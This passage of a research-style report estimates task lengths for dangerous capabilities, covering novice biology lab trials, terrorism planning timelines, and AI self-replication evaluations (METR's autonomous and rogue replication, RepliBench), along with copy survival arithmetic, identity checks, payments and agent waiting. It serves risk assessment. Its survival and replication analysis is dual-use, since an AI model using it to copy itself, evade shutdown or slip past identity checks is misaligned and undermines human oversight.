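Expert-hours suit computer work partly because mistakes show up quickly. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tests (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot. When a script wouldn't run, an assistant showed the model the error message, and the model consistently fixed the mistake in one attempt. Someone doing the same work by hand gets no error message. Cells can take days to grow, and if they die, the cause could be a contaminated bottle, a clumsy movement or a misread instruction.

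The labour in a laboratory task therefore depends heavily on how often people have to repeat it. If one run takes h hours of work and succeeds with probability p, the expected labour is h/p. For a 10-hour run, that is 12.5 hours for someone who succeeds 80% of the time and 100 hours for someone who succeeds 10% of the time, even if both work at the same speed from the same instructions. The second person has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The formula is rough because practice raises p, but estimating the hours still largely means estimating p. Since p depends on manual skill, a description of the task isn't enough to estimate it.

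Professional laboratories have trouble repeating published work too. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and repeated 50 (26%). Some of the obstacles arose in planning, so these figures don't give a failure rate for the bench work itself. According to a companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the obstacles included poor documentation of the original methods and researchers who did not share data or materials.

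The 29 papers for which the project published a detailed plan give a better indication of difficulties in the laboratory. Work on 11 of them stopped early or remained incomplete, and *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* attributes this partly to "mundane technical or unanticipated methodological challenges".

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far beginners get in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous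 answers.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. They worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials but together modelled a workflow that could be misused. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence.

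Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed that sequence. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In a later analysis of all five tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further in almost every task, even those they didn't finish more often.

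The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would complete the core sequence with AI and 18.8% without it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Like the experts at Baltic Cyber Shield, they overestimated success and so would have underestimated the time needed.

The trial has useful timing data for only two tasks. The first, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, took a median of two days with AI and three without. It is among the most basic laboratory skills, but those who succeeded still needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without.

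The second task was cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing. The median time to success was 31 days with AI and 45 without. At 20 hours of sessions a week, that is about 89 and 129 hours, but both figures are upper limits on the labour because participants also worked on other tasks in those weeks and spent part of the time waiting for cells to grow. Hong and colleagues therefore treat these times as a measure of overall efficiency rather than of speed at one task.

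No median exists for the other tasks or for the core sequence, because fewer than half of the participants succeeded. The researchers also calculated the average number of days participants spent without success, up to a cut-off. For the core sequence, this average was 52 days in both groups with a cut-off of 53, so it mostly reflects when the trial ended.

The median number of attempts is misleading for the harder tasks because it leaves out everyone who was still failing when the trial ended. People who succeeded at these tasks took a median of two attempts, fewer than for measuring liquids.

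### Completion time when one in seventeen finishes

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, and their results support several very different completion times. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. This total includes work on tasks outside the core sequence, so the figures below are rough.

| What the figure describes | Hours |
|---|---|
| Labour of a person who finished | At most 156 |
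| Labour of the whole group for each person who finished | About 2,500 |
| Median time, if completion times are log-normal and vary as much as those of METR's baseliners | About 500 |
| Median time, if the chance of finishing is the same in every hour | About 1,700 |
| Median time, if most of the others would never finish | None exists |

The two estimated medians differ by a factor of more than three, although they come from the same nine successes. Novices probably vary more than METR's professionals, which would make the log-normal estimate longer. Data from the first 156 hours cannot determine which assumption holds afterwards.

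Success also seems to have depended more on the person than on luck. The published results imply that 26 people succeeded at one of the two harder core tasks and 23 at the other. If the two outcomes were independent, about four people would have succeeded at both, but at least nine did. Attendance explains some of this overlap, because 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and differences in ability probably explain some too.

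An organiser who could identify the able people in advance would therefore need at most 156 hours of labour, while one who recruited novices at random might need 2,500 hours per success. Neither figure is in expert-hours, because this trial, like RAND's, did not time any experts.

The real pathway would be longer in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied, and they did not have to join the tasks into one process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve.

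### Biology tasks at a computer

Experts have attempted timed biology tasks at a computer, but most of the published times are limits the researchers set in advance. In ABC-Bench, biologists with a doctorate or similar experience had up to five hours for each of three tasks, such as writing a script for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues report 34 scored attempts and a total of 175 hours of work. This is exactly 35 times five hours, so it may be the time allowed rather than the time used, though the biologists said they used most of the five hours.

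The biologists' average scores were between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, so five hours was usually not enough to complete a task. But this is weak evidence that the biology itself takes an expert more than five hours, because the tasks also required code and some biologists made programming errors. For at least one of the tasks, an expert would normally use dedicated design software and might finish much sooner. All eight models tested outperformed the median biologist, but for the same reasons this does not establish that their time horizons exceed five hours.

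Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have used these tasks in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Other benchmarks have similar gaps in their human times:

- *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein-design skills, had 11 experts attempt three tasks with limits of one, two and four hours. Its developers chose the limits after consulting experts of their own.
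- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, allowed novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on the shorter tests.
- GeneBench-Pro contains 129 problems in analysing biological data. According to *BixBench3* (2026), its authors estimate that each would take an expert 10 to 40 hours without help.

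The three tasks in ABC-Bench correspond to steps in a longer, potentially harmful pathway, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out other steps. At five hours each, the tasks total 15 hours. If the laboratory steps took another 156 hours, the length of Hong's trial, the computer tasks would make up 9% of the total. If an expert could do the laboratory steps in 40 hours, the computer tasks' share would be 27%. Both percentages are illustrative and would be lower if the totals included time spent obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory.

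On these assumptions, 73% to 91% of the labour would remain even if an AI system did all the computer work instantly. Faster design also doesn't remove the need to test the result. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes the move to the physical world as a significant pinch point and repeated real-world testing as unavoidable.

Much of the difficulty can lie in a small share of the hours. In Hong's trial, one task stopped many more people than cell culture did. It began with choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which is largely computer work, and the AI models often got these choices wrong. A better model might remove that obstacle while saving few hours.

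The two novice studies show that results at a computer predict laboratory results poorly. Both used AI models from around mid-2025. In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. In the laboratory study, a slightly smaller share of novices completed the core sequence with AI than without it.

### Skills that written methods leave out

One explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice or by watching someone else and that written methods leave out. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that AI can help a great deal if the hard part of building a biological weapon is finding information, but less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

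Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made the best-known case that such knowledge is the main barrier. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) drew on the histories of past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that success depended on intangible factors as well as on gathering the right information and expertise. According to a summary of her views (George Mason University, 2024), policymakers tend to borrow their assumptions from nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is scarce material. She thinks acquiring the knowledge is the greater obstacle for biological weapons.

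If she is right, an accurate figure for an expert's time on a task can still badly understate the time a beginner needs, because it leaves out the years the expert took to learn it. How much AI could shorten that learning depends on the kind of knowledge. Zhang, whose taxonomy of threat actors was the source of the earlier breakdown of dwell times, follows the sociologist Harry Collins in dividing tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal forms.

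Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, such as a trick that everyone in one laboratory knows. AI could plausibly supply some of it. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand, and takes practice no matter what advice a person gets. Communal knowledge belongs to a group, so it can't be measured in one person's hours.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that safety assessments underestimate the danger from AI, partly because assessors wrongly assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson (2023), in a paper that first appeared about a decade earlier, take a position in between, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

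Hong's trial partly supports both sides. Cell culture was the task that Hong and colleagues thought people traditionally learned from a mentor, but 95 of the 153 participants (62%) mastered it without one. They describe this as much better than expected, though they had assumed that 53% of people without AI would succeed, and 55% did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Revill and Jefferson's view, since a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

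The low completion rate for the core sequence fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view better, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because many participants failed at a task where they had trouble with explicit information, such as which materials to request. The trial also couldn't test the further claim in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that assessments underestimate the difficulty of integrating the stages of a weapons programme, because participants never had to integrate them.

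### How long terrorists prepare

Records of terrorism cases also provide evidence, measured in calendar time. Zhang cites figures that Smith and colleagues published in 2017 from the American Terrorism Study, a database covering 1980 to 2016. Of its 1,360 cases, 272 (20%) had usable timing information. About 5% of these involved less than a day of planning, and 98% ended within three years.

Zhang divides the 272 cases into quarters: up to 20 days, 21 to 95 days, 96 to 285 days, and 286 days or more. That puts the median at about 95 days. Zhang also gives the interquartile range (the middle half of cases) as 20 to 95 days, but by the quarters listed it would be about 20 to 285 days.

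If the quarters are right, most of these plotters took longer than the eight weeks Hong's participants had, and a quarter took at least five times as long. Someone who failed in the trial might have succeeded with the time many plotters take. But the data cover terrorism in general, and preparation that involves laboratory work could take much longer than preparation for a shooting.

The missing 80% of cases may also differ from the rest, since a plot that left a clear trail is easier to date. Zhang treats the figures only as rough proxies. Investigators reconstruct such timelines from court records, surveillance footage, financial transactions and witnesses. These sources can date a purchase or a meeting but, like dwell times, don't show how many hours anyone worked.

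## Setting up self-replication

An AI system replicates itself when it gets a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. Evaluators test for this ability because copies outside their developer's control might be hard to shut down. No person has ever replicated themselves this way, so evaluators have no human time to measure. They also have no past cases to reconstruct. Intruders and terrorists leave at least some records, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

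Analysts can still put hours on parts of the process, but evaluators disagree about what the parts are.

### What counts as replication

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described METR's first tests of "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, spend it on more computing power, install itself on new machines, improve itself, and change its approach when something fails. It doesn't have to steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), because METR wanted the threshold to apply even if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

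The tasks in AISI's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, cover obtaining weights and computing power, getting a copy running on that computing power, and keeping it there. METR's "rogue replication" threat model emphasizes survival more. METR defines rogue replication as an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown.

These differences could greatly change an estimate in expert-hours. If the weights are already public, the system doesn't need to steal them, which might otherwise be the longest part of the pathway. If it has to earn its own money, the pathway also includes running a small business, legal or criminal.

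### The tests and their missing hours

METR's 12 tasks from 2023 ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had consented. Four agents, built on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, tried each task once. They succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but that the tests couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models.

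The body of the paper describes difficulty only in words, ranging from easy for the language models of the time to nearly as difficult as ARA itself. It gives no human times, and the descriptions can't be converted into hours.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a personal sketch by a researcher on the same team, comes slightly closer to expressing tasks in expert time. It measures the size of one task by the price of a freelance job, about $2,000. That would be 40 hours at $50 an hour or 20 hours at $100, but METR later found that job prices did not predict whether a model would succeed. For another task, the pass mark is halfway between the score of a basic method and the score a skilled researcher could reach in a day. As in RE-Bench, the time is set in advance, not measured.

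RepliBench has 20 evaluations, and AISI has published a trend for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded a 60% success rate by summer 2025. In the same report, AISI gives expert-estimated lengths for its software and cyber tasks, but it presents the self-replication results only as success rates.

Those success rates are still enough to estimate a rough growth rate. If the steepness in the formula for p(t) is 1, a rise from 5% to 60% means that t/h fell from 19 to 0.67. The human time t did not change, so the horizon h must have grown about 28-fold. That is 4.8 doublings in roughly 30 months, or one every six months, close to METR's long-run figure for software. The doubling time depends heavily on the steepness, and would be four months with a steepness of 0.66 and twelve with a steepness of 2. The calculation also treats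 the 11 tasks as if they were all the same length.

The level of the horizon is much harder to recover. With GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a steepness of 1, a 60% success rate corresponds to a task of about an hour and a half. But this estimate is circular in the same way as BRIDGE, because it uses the model's horizon to infer the task length, and a person might actually need ten minutes or a week for these tasks.

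An average success rate of 60% can also hide a step that no model can do. If models always succeeded at seven tasks and always failed at four, the average would be 64%. AISI found uneven results in the third quarter of 2025, when the five best models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at getting a copy running and keeping it there. It also warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

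*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested the later steps in a laboratory. Without human assistance, an agent had to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. The milestones for the copying stage are finding the model's files, transferring them and getting the copy to answer requests. These milestones measure the agent's progress but not how long a person would have taken to do the same work.

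The agents built on Claude and GPT models copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5, instead of their own, so they were not strictly self-replicating. The task tests most of the same skills, but it leaves out stealing closely guarded weights, which a proprietary model would have to do before it could copy itself.

### METR's 20 hours

METR comes closest to stating a duration in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. To assess whether OpenAI's models could become capable of rogue replication within six months, METR extrapolated the trend using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumed OpenAI had equally capable models 60 days before the release, and it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would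 stay below 20 hours.

METR judged a horizon of that length still too short for rogue replication. This implies that the required horizon is more than 20 hours, by an unknown amount. It doesn't imply that rogue replication is a 20-hour task. A model with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes and a steepness of 1 would complete a 20-hour task 40% of the time, which would not be reassuring if one such task were enough for rogue replication.

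METR bases its conclusion on two other arguments. A system hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to carry out much more complex operations and succeed far more than 50% of the time. Agents also tend to do worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks.

The evaluation does estimate a time for one component. METR lists setting up a language model to keep running through hardware failures as an example of a task that would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours. This is ordinary engineering that a replicating system might also need. METR had not built the task, so the figure is only an estimate. It has no upper limit, and METR notes that some versions of its examples could take less than 20 hours.

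METR's six-month forecast ended in May 2026, and its task suite can no longer show whether the strongest models are below 20 hours.

### Timing an engineer instead

Since a person can't self-replicate, the closest human equivalent is a systems engineer's work installing someone else's model on a new server. Researchers could legally time an engineer doing this with an open model and a rented machine. In a similar METR task from 2023, the agent had to set up an open model on a cloud server with an account already provided.

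The engineer's time would depend heavily on experience. Someone who installs models every week might finish in an hour, while a good programmer new to the work might need days. An AI system may have been trained on a lot of text about installing models but have little information about its own set-up, so it isn't obvious which person to compare it with.

In 2023, this lack of self-knowledge caused some agents to fail. Some shut down their own process, and others stopped because their software treated part of their output as a signal to stop. A human engineer can't make these mistakes because the engineer isn't running on the machine under repair. The time an engineer takes therefore wouldn't reflect this difficulty, though newer models may handle it better.

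The comparison can also overstate the work. An engineer has to learn what the client wants, while an AI system could carry its own code and installation notes to every new machine. After the first copy, a script might do most of the work. Ten installations would then take far less than ten times the work of one, so it matters whether an estimate refers to the first copy or the tenth.

### Survival has no completion time

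A copy that is running today can still lose its server tomorrow, so staying online has no end point and no completion time to measure. Evaluators therefore test tasks that do end. In METR's 2023 suite, agents had to write a program that restarts them after a crash, and the final milestone in the 2026 test is a copy that answers requests.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation* accepts that a laboratory can't directly test whether a system would avoid being shut down. Its sketched threshold instead requires that the system be "plausibly resilient" to opposition and able to go from one copy to a few, on the assumption that a few could become many. Both shortcuts make the threshold easier to reach, so the test errs on the side of caution. They leave the evaluator to judge how long a copy survives.

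One alternative is to count upkeep as a series of short jobs. Suppose each copy has one problem a week that an expert could fix in two hours, and the copy is lost if it fails to fix the problem. With a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 1, the chance of fixing each problem is 86%. The copy then has a 21% chance of lasting ten weeks and a 2% chance of lasting half a year. For a 50% chance of lasting a year, it would need a 98.7% chance of fixing each problem, which requires a horizon of about 149 hours.

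The required horizon is almost four working weeks, even though no job in this example takes longer than two hours. This result depends on the top of the fitted curve, where success is close to certain and where METR considers its measurements least informative. It also assumes that every failure is fatal, whereas a system that can retry would last longer.

Having several copies would help too. If five copies each have a 21% chance of lasting ten weeks, and they fail independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one lasts. In practice the failures may not be independent, because a change in one cloud company's security checks could remove every copy that company hosts.

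Whether a population of copies grows depends on how fast the AI system actually works, as well as on how difficult the tasks are. If a copy lasts 20 days on average and makes a new one every 10 days, it leaves two successors and the population grows. If defenders cut its average life to five days, it leaves half a successor on average and the population dies out. Predicting which will happen requires the AI system's own running time and data on how quickly companies find and remove such copies, neither of which a time horizon provides.

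### Identity checks and payments

Opening an account with a cloud company might take a person ten minutes, including a passport check. Under the formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 1 would complete a ten-minute task 99% of the time. But an AI system has no passport, so if the check works, the system fails every time, however good it is at longer tasks.

A fairer human comparison would be someone who also has to get an account without revealing who they are. That person might take hours or weeks, depending more on the company's defences than on their own skill. Estimating this time raises the same problems as estimating how long crimes take.

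Evaluators have handled these checks differently. Because agents in 2023 often failed to create online accounts, Kinniment and colleagues supplied the accounts for most tasks. One agent that tried to sign up for web hosting gave up on the first provider when it met a security check. The personal sketch excludes bot detection from its basic account task and treats getting past such checks as a separate, harder task. RepliBench includes simplified versions of the know-your-customer checks that financial companies use to verify a customer's identity.

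Each choice gives this step a different length. Supplying the account reduces it to almost nothing, while a realistic check could make it the longest step in the pathway. A human accomplice could also open the account in minutes, so anyone estimating the step's length has to specify whether the system is acting alone.

A bank may hold a transfer for several days, whoever requested it. The wait adds no expert-hours to the task, and a person can do other work in the meantime at little cost. An AI system on a rented server, however, has to keep paying for the server while it waits, and the attempt can end if its money runs out before the transfer clears.

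## Labour, waiting time and calendar time

How long a task takes can mean three different things. Labour time is the hours someone spends working on the task. Waiting time is time that must pass regardless of effort, as when a bank holds a transfer, cells grow, or a target takes a day to answer an email. Calendar time runs from the start of the pathway to its end and includes the labour, the waits, and any nights and weekends in between.

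Time horizons are comparable with labour time, not with calendar measures such as dwell time. According to METR (2026), the horizon is the "amount of serial human labor" that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" labour is work that one person does step by step, so it excludes hours that a group could work in parallel.

### The same labour with different waits

Suppose two pathways each take an expert 40 hours of labour. One also includes 10 hours of unavoidable waiting and the other 1,000, and nobody can do any of the work during the waits. This example ignores sleep to keep the arithmetic simple.

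| | Short wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|
| Labour at human speed | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Waiting | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Total at human speed | 50 hours | 1,040 hours |
| Total if labour is ten times faster | 14 hours | 1,004 hours |
| Total if labour takes no time at all | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |

The two pathways take the same number of expert-hours, so a model's horizon predicts the same chance of success for both. But an AI system that works ten times as fast as the expert cuts the calendar time of the first pathway by a factor of 3.6 and that of the second by only 4%, which still leaves about six weeks to detect the second.

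Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument about computers with many processors. If labour makes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole pathway becomes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Labour takes up 80% of the time in the first pathway and under 4% in the second. S therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 5 for the first and 1.04 for the second, however large s becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time, doing it 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235. These are worked examples, not measurements, but they show that extrapolating from one accelerated stage to the whole process can be misleading.

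### From workload to elapsed time

The research fellow who put the SolarWinds attack at 64,000 hours also proposed a way to convert a workload into elapsed time for a group of AI agents. Without a further factor that the fellow added for human oversight, the formula is

T = W / (N × V)

where W is the workload in expert-hours, N is the number of agents and V is their speed relative to a person. A workload of 10,000 hours would take 100 agents, each five times as fast as a person, 20 hours.

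For the SolarWinds attackers, W = 64,000, N = 200 and V = 1, so the formula gives 320 hours, or eight 40-hour weeks. That is the working time the fellow had assumed for each attacker, and it leaves out the other 53 weeks of the operation.

An AI system could also shorten the eight working weeks, because it doesn't need nights or weekends off. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An agent working at human speed around the clock would finish a week's work in under two days.

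The formula also assumes that the work divides perfectly, so that 100 agents can each do a hundredth of it and none has to wait for another. Most projects contain steps that need the results of earlier ones. The longest chain of such steps is the critical path. If L is the labour on that chain, T can't be less than L/V, however many agents there are. Provided that no agent sits idle while a step is ready to start, T also can't be more than

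L/V + (W − L) / (N × V)

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 hours lie on the critical path, and agents are again five times as fast as people.

| Agents | Time if the work divides perfectly | Time with a 1,000-hour critical path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 10 | 200 hours | 200 to 380 hours |
| 100 | 20 hours | 200 to 218 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 200 to 202 hours |

The fellow's 20 hours becomes at least 200. Going from one agent to ten saves at least 1,620 hours, while adding another 90 saves at most 180.

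Waits on the critical path add their full length to the total time. If the critical path includes 1,000 hours of waiting, even 1,000 agents would need at least 1,200 hours, or 50 days. A wait elsewhere may add nothing, because other work can continue during it. Speeding up labour off the critical path may also save no time. As *Between Spark and Silicon* notes, producing a design sooner doesn't help if it would have been ready before the next compulsory review anyway.

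The critical path limits how soon a pathway can end, but it doesn't measure how hard the pathway is. A chain of 1,000 hours could be 500 two-hour steps, each with a clear result to hand on, or a single problem that occupies someone for six months. The single problem would need a far longer horizon, so the figure to compare with a horizon is the labour in the largest piece that can't be split. That piece is difficult to find in long projects. METR points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration, whereas every task in its suite is self-contained.

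### Teams of agents in practice

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how much time teams of one to five AI agents saved on programming projects of 20 subtasks, varying how many subtasks depended on others. When 16 subtasks were interdependent, adding agents gave almost no speed-up. When 18 were independent, the typical speed-up was 2.19, where Amdahl's law would allow at most 1.8 with two agents and 3.6 with five.

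Of the three models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to the limit. The researchers had also assigned the subtasks in advance. When teams had to divide the work themselves, they had further problems, such as agents making conflicting changes to the same files. Results from five agents on small coding projects are weak evidence about 100 agents on an intrusion, but they give no reason to think the larger team would finish in the formula's 20 hours.

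Coordination gets harder as a team grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the observation that when people are added to a late software project, the communication burden grows with the square of their number. Five agents form 10 pairs that might need to communicate, and 100 agents form 4,950. A hierarchy avoids most of those conversations, but one slow agent may hold up the rest.

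The same paper also includes a counterargument, Gustafson's law. Extra workers may not finish a fixed job much sooner, but they can do more jobs in the same time. This helps an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they compromise. Lohn (2025) observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that scale can then substitute for speed. Attacking many organisations at once makes at least one success by a deadline more likely, even though the critical path of each attack is unchanged.

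### What else fills the calendar

Even harmless computer work takes much longer than its running time. METR needs about 1,000 agent runs to measure one model's time horizon. The runs should take about a day, but the measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check the results for cheating.

A harmful pathway has further delays. Buyers have to wait for suppliers to ship equipment, although an organised buyer can order early and work in the meantime. A phishing email produces nothing until someone opens it. Lohn adds that the stages of a cyberattack often depend on one another and can recur, since an intruder who has studied the target from outside may have to study it again from inside. The whole campaign stays slow if any stage does.

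Attackers may also wait on purpose, either to keep defenders from observing a technique and adapting to it, or to time an attack on a power grid for the coldest week of winter. They could shorten this delay by accepting more risk or less damage, so it isn't waiting time in the strict sense. Deliberate delays and strict waiting time are hard to tell apart in records of past campaigns, so those records may make a pathway look slower than it has to be.

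Faster labour could even remove some of the waiting. States sometimes break into critical infrastructure in peacetime because they couldn't do it quickly enough once a crisis began. Lohn suggests that an attacker who could get in within days would have less need to prepare in advance. Calendar time would then fall by more than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law treats the waiting as fixed.

Total waiting time also depends on the number of attempts if each one requires a wait. Suppose a laboratory step involves ten days of waiting and works one time in four. If attempts follow one another, success takes 40 days on average. Advice that raised the success rate to one in two would cut this to 20 days without speeding up either the work or the growth. A higher success rate may partly explain why participants with AI in Hong and colleagues' trial mastered cell culture sooner than those without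 it.

### Automated laboratories

"Self-driving" laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software helps choose the next ones, test how far the physical part can shrink. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a better catalyst that took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. The twelvefold gain is partly a guess, because nobody ran the 60-week version. The review credits both automation and human expertise in the software's learning process, which suggests that some of the saving came from choosing better experiments. The search still took five weeks, even though it involved chemicals rather than living cells, which need time to grow.

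Some laboratory waiting results from poor scheduling. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) lists queues for equipment, rigid ordering and fixed waits that continue after they have served their purpose. Software could end such waits early and let several experiments share preparation. The paper argues that without these changes, a laboratory working with AI agents would quickly become the bottleneck, and most of the agents' ideas would go untested. An estimate based on how long a procedure normally takes may therefore include hours that a better-run laboratory would save.

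The remaining waiting time is harder to remove. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes agents that can take over much of the planning, analysis and writing, but testing a hypothesis still requires a real experiment. In most self-driving laboratories, a person still decides whether a proposed set of experiments is feasible and useful. Someone without access to such a laboratory would gain none of these savings.

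### Whether waiting is hard for an AI system

An AI system can wait while doing almost no work if something else prompts it to resume. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a system in which an agent hands a long job to a supercomputer and can then shut down completely. A separate service monitors the job and wakes the agent with a short summary. *FAME* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent's saved state includes its next step.

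A person who returns to a project after six weeks has forgotten details, while a restored agent can start from exactly the text it left. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), idle agents use no GPU computing power, but if storage runs short, an agent has to reprocess its context when it resumes. These designs would also reduce the cost of waiting on a rented server, as long as the small program that wakes the agent keeps running.

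Waiting is harder when the agent has to decide for itself when to look. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated websites where an agent had to notice an event, such as a new job advertisement, and respond. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% at a cost of $4.65 when it could only sleep for a chosen time. The same model completed 69% for $0.48 when it had a tool that woke it once a stated condition was met, so the difference came from the software around the model.

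Agents fail in stranger ways when they have to wait longer. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents follow several weeks of replayed news, market data and social media on a simulated clock. One agent that was supposed to deliver a daily digest did so for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver everything else on the last day. Others picked a poor checking schedule at the start and kept it. Repeated runs of the same model with the same software also differed widely.

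A fixed schedule prevented some of these failures. On the digest task, the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 100% when scheduled jobs triggered it. Jin and colleagues left out some of the strongest models because of their cost, so the failures may be weak evidence about the models a well-funded attacker could use.

Remembering to act later is a separate skill. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it with a simulated week of errands and appointments, in which agents had to carry out planned actions at the right moment while busy with other tasks. The best set-up scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed and mistimed actions. Agents did far worse when they had to check a source, such as an inbox, without being prompted.

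*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a language model observes tokens, not elapsed time, so a pause of a month can look the same as a pause of a second. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. Astra was not always working for the whole time, however, since in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then slept.

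In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents reached a deal almost every time when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if they were told how much time remained.

Expert-hours don't measure the difficulty of monitoring something over a long wait. Checking an inbox for two minutes a day over six weeks adds about an hour and a half of labour to a pathway, which a model with a 12-hour horizon should handle easily. But an agent that doesn't check the inbox on the one day the target replies has failed, however well it can do the rest.

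## Missing context and disorder in real operations

An estimate of labour hours can be accurate even when the work it measures is unlike a real operation. METR designs its test tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the written instructions. The tasks also mostly lack the confusion, opposition and damaging mistakes of real work. An attacker may know more than a newcomer, but will usually face more disorder than a test contains.

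### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from four tasks. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from METR's own code, split one in two to make six tasks, and recorded how long the maintainers needed for each. Contractors attempted four of the six. Maintainers scored the solutions as they would review any proposed change, giving 1 to work they could accept unchanged and 0.25 to work that still needed changes.

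| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

The ratios differ by a factor of three, but the extra time is similar in every row. The pattern looks more like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes for getting oriented than a multiplier.

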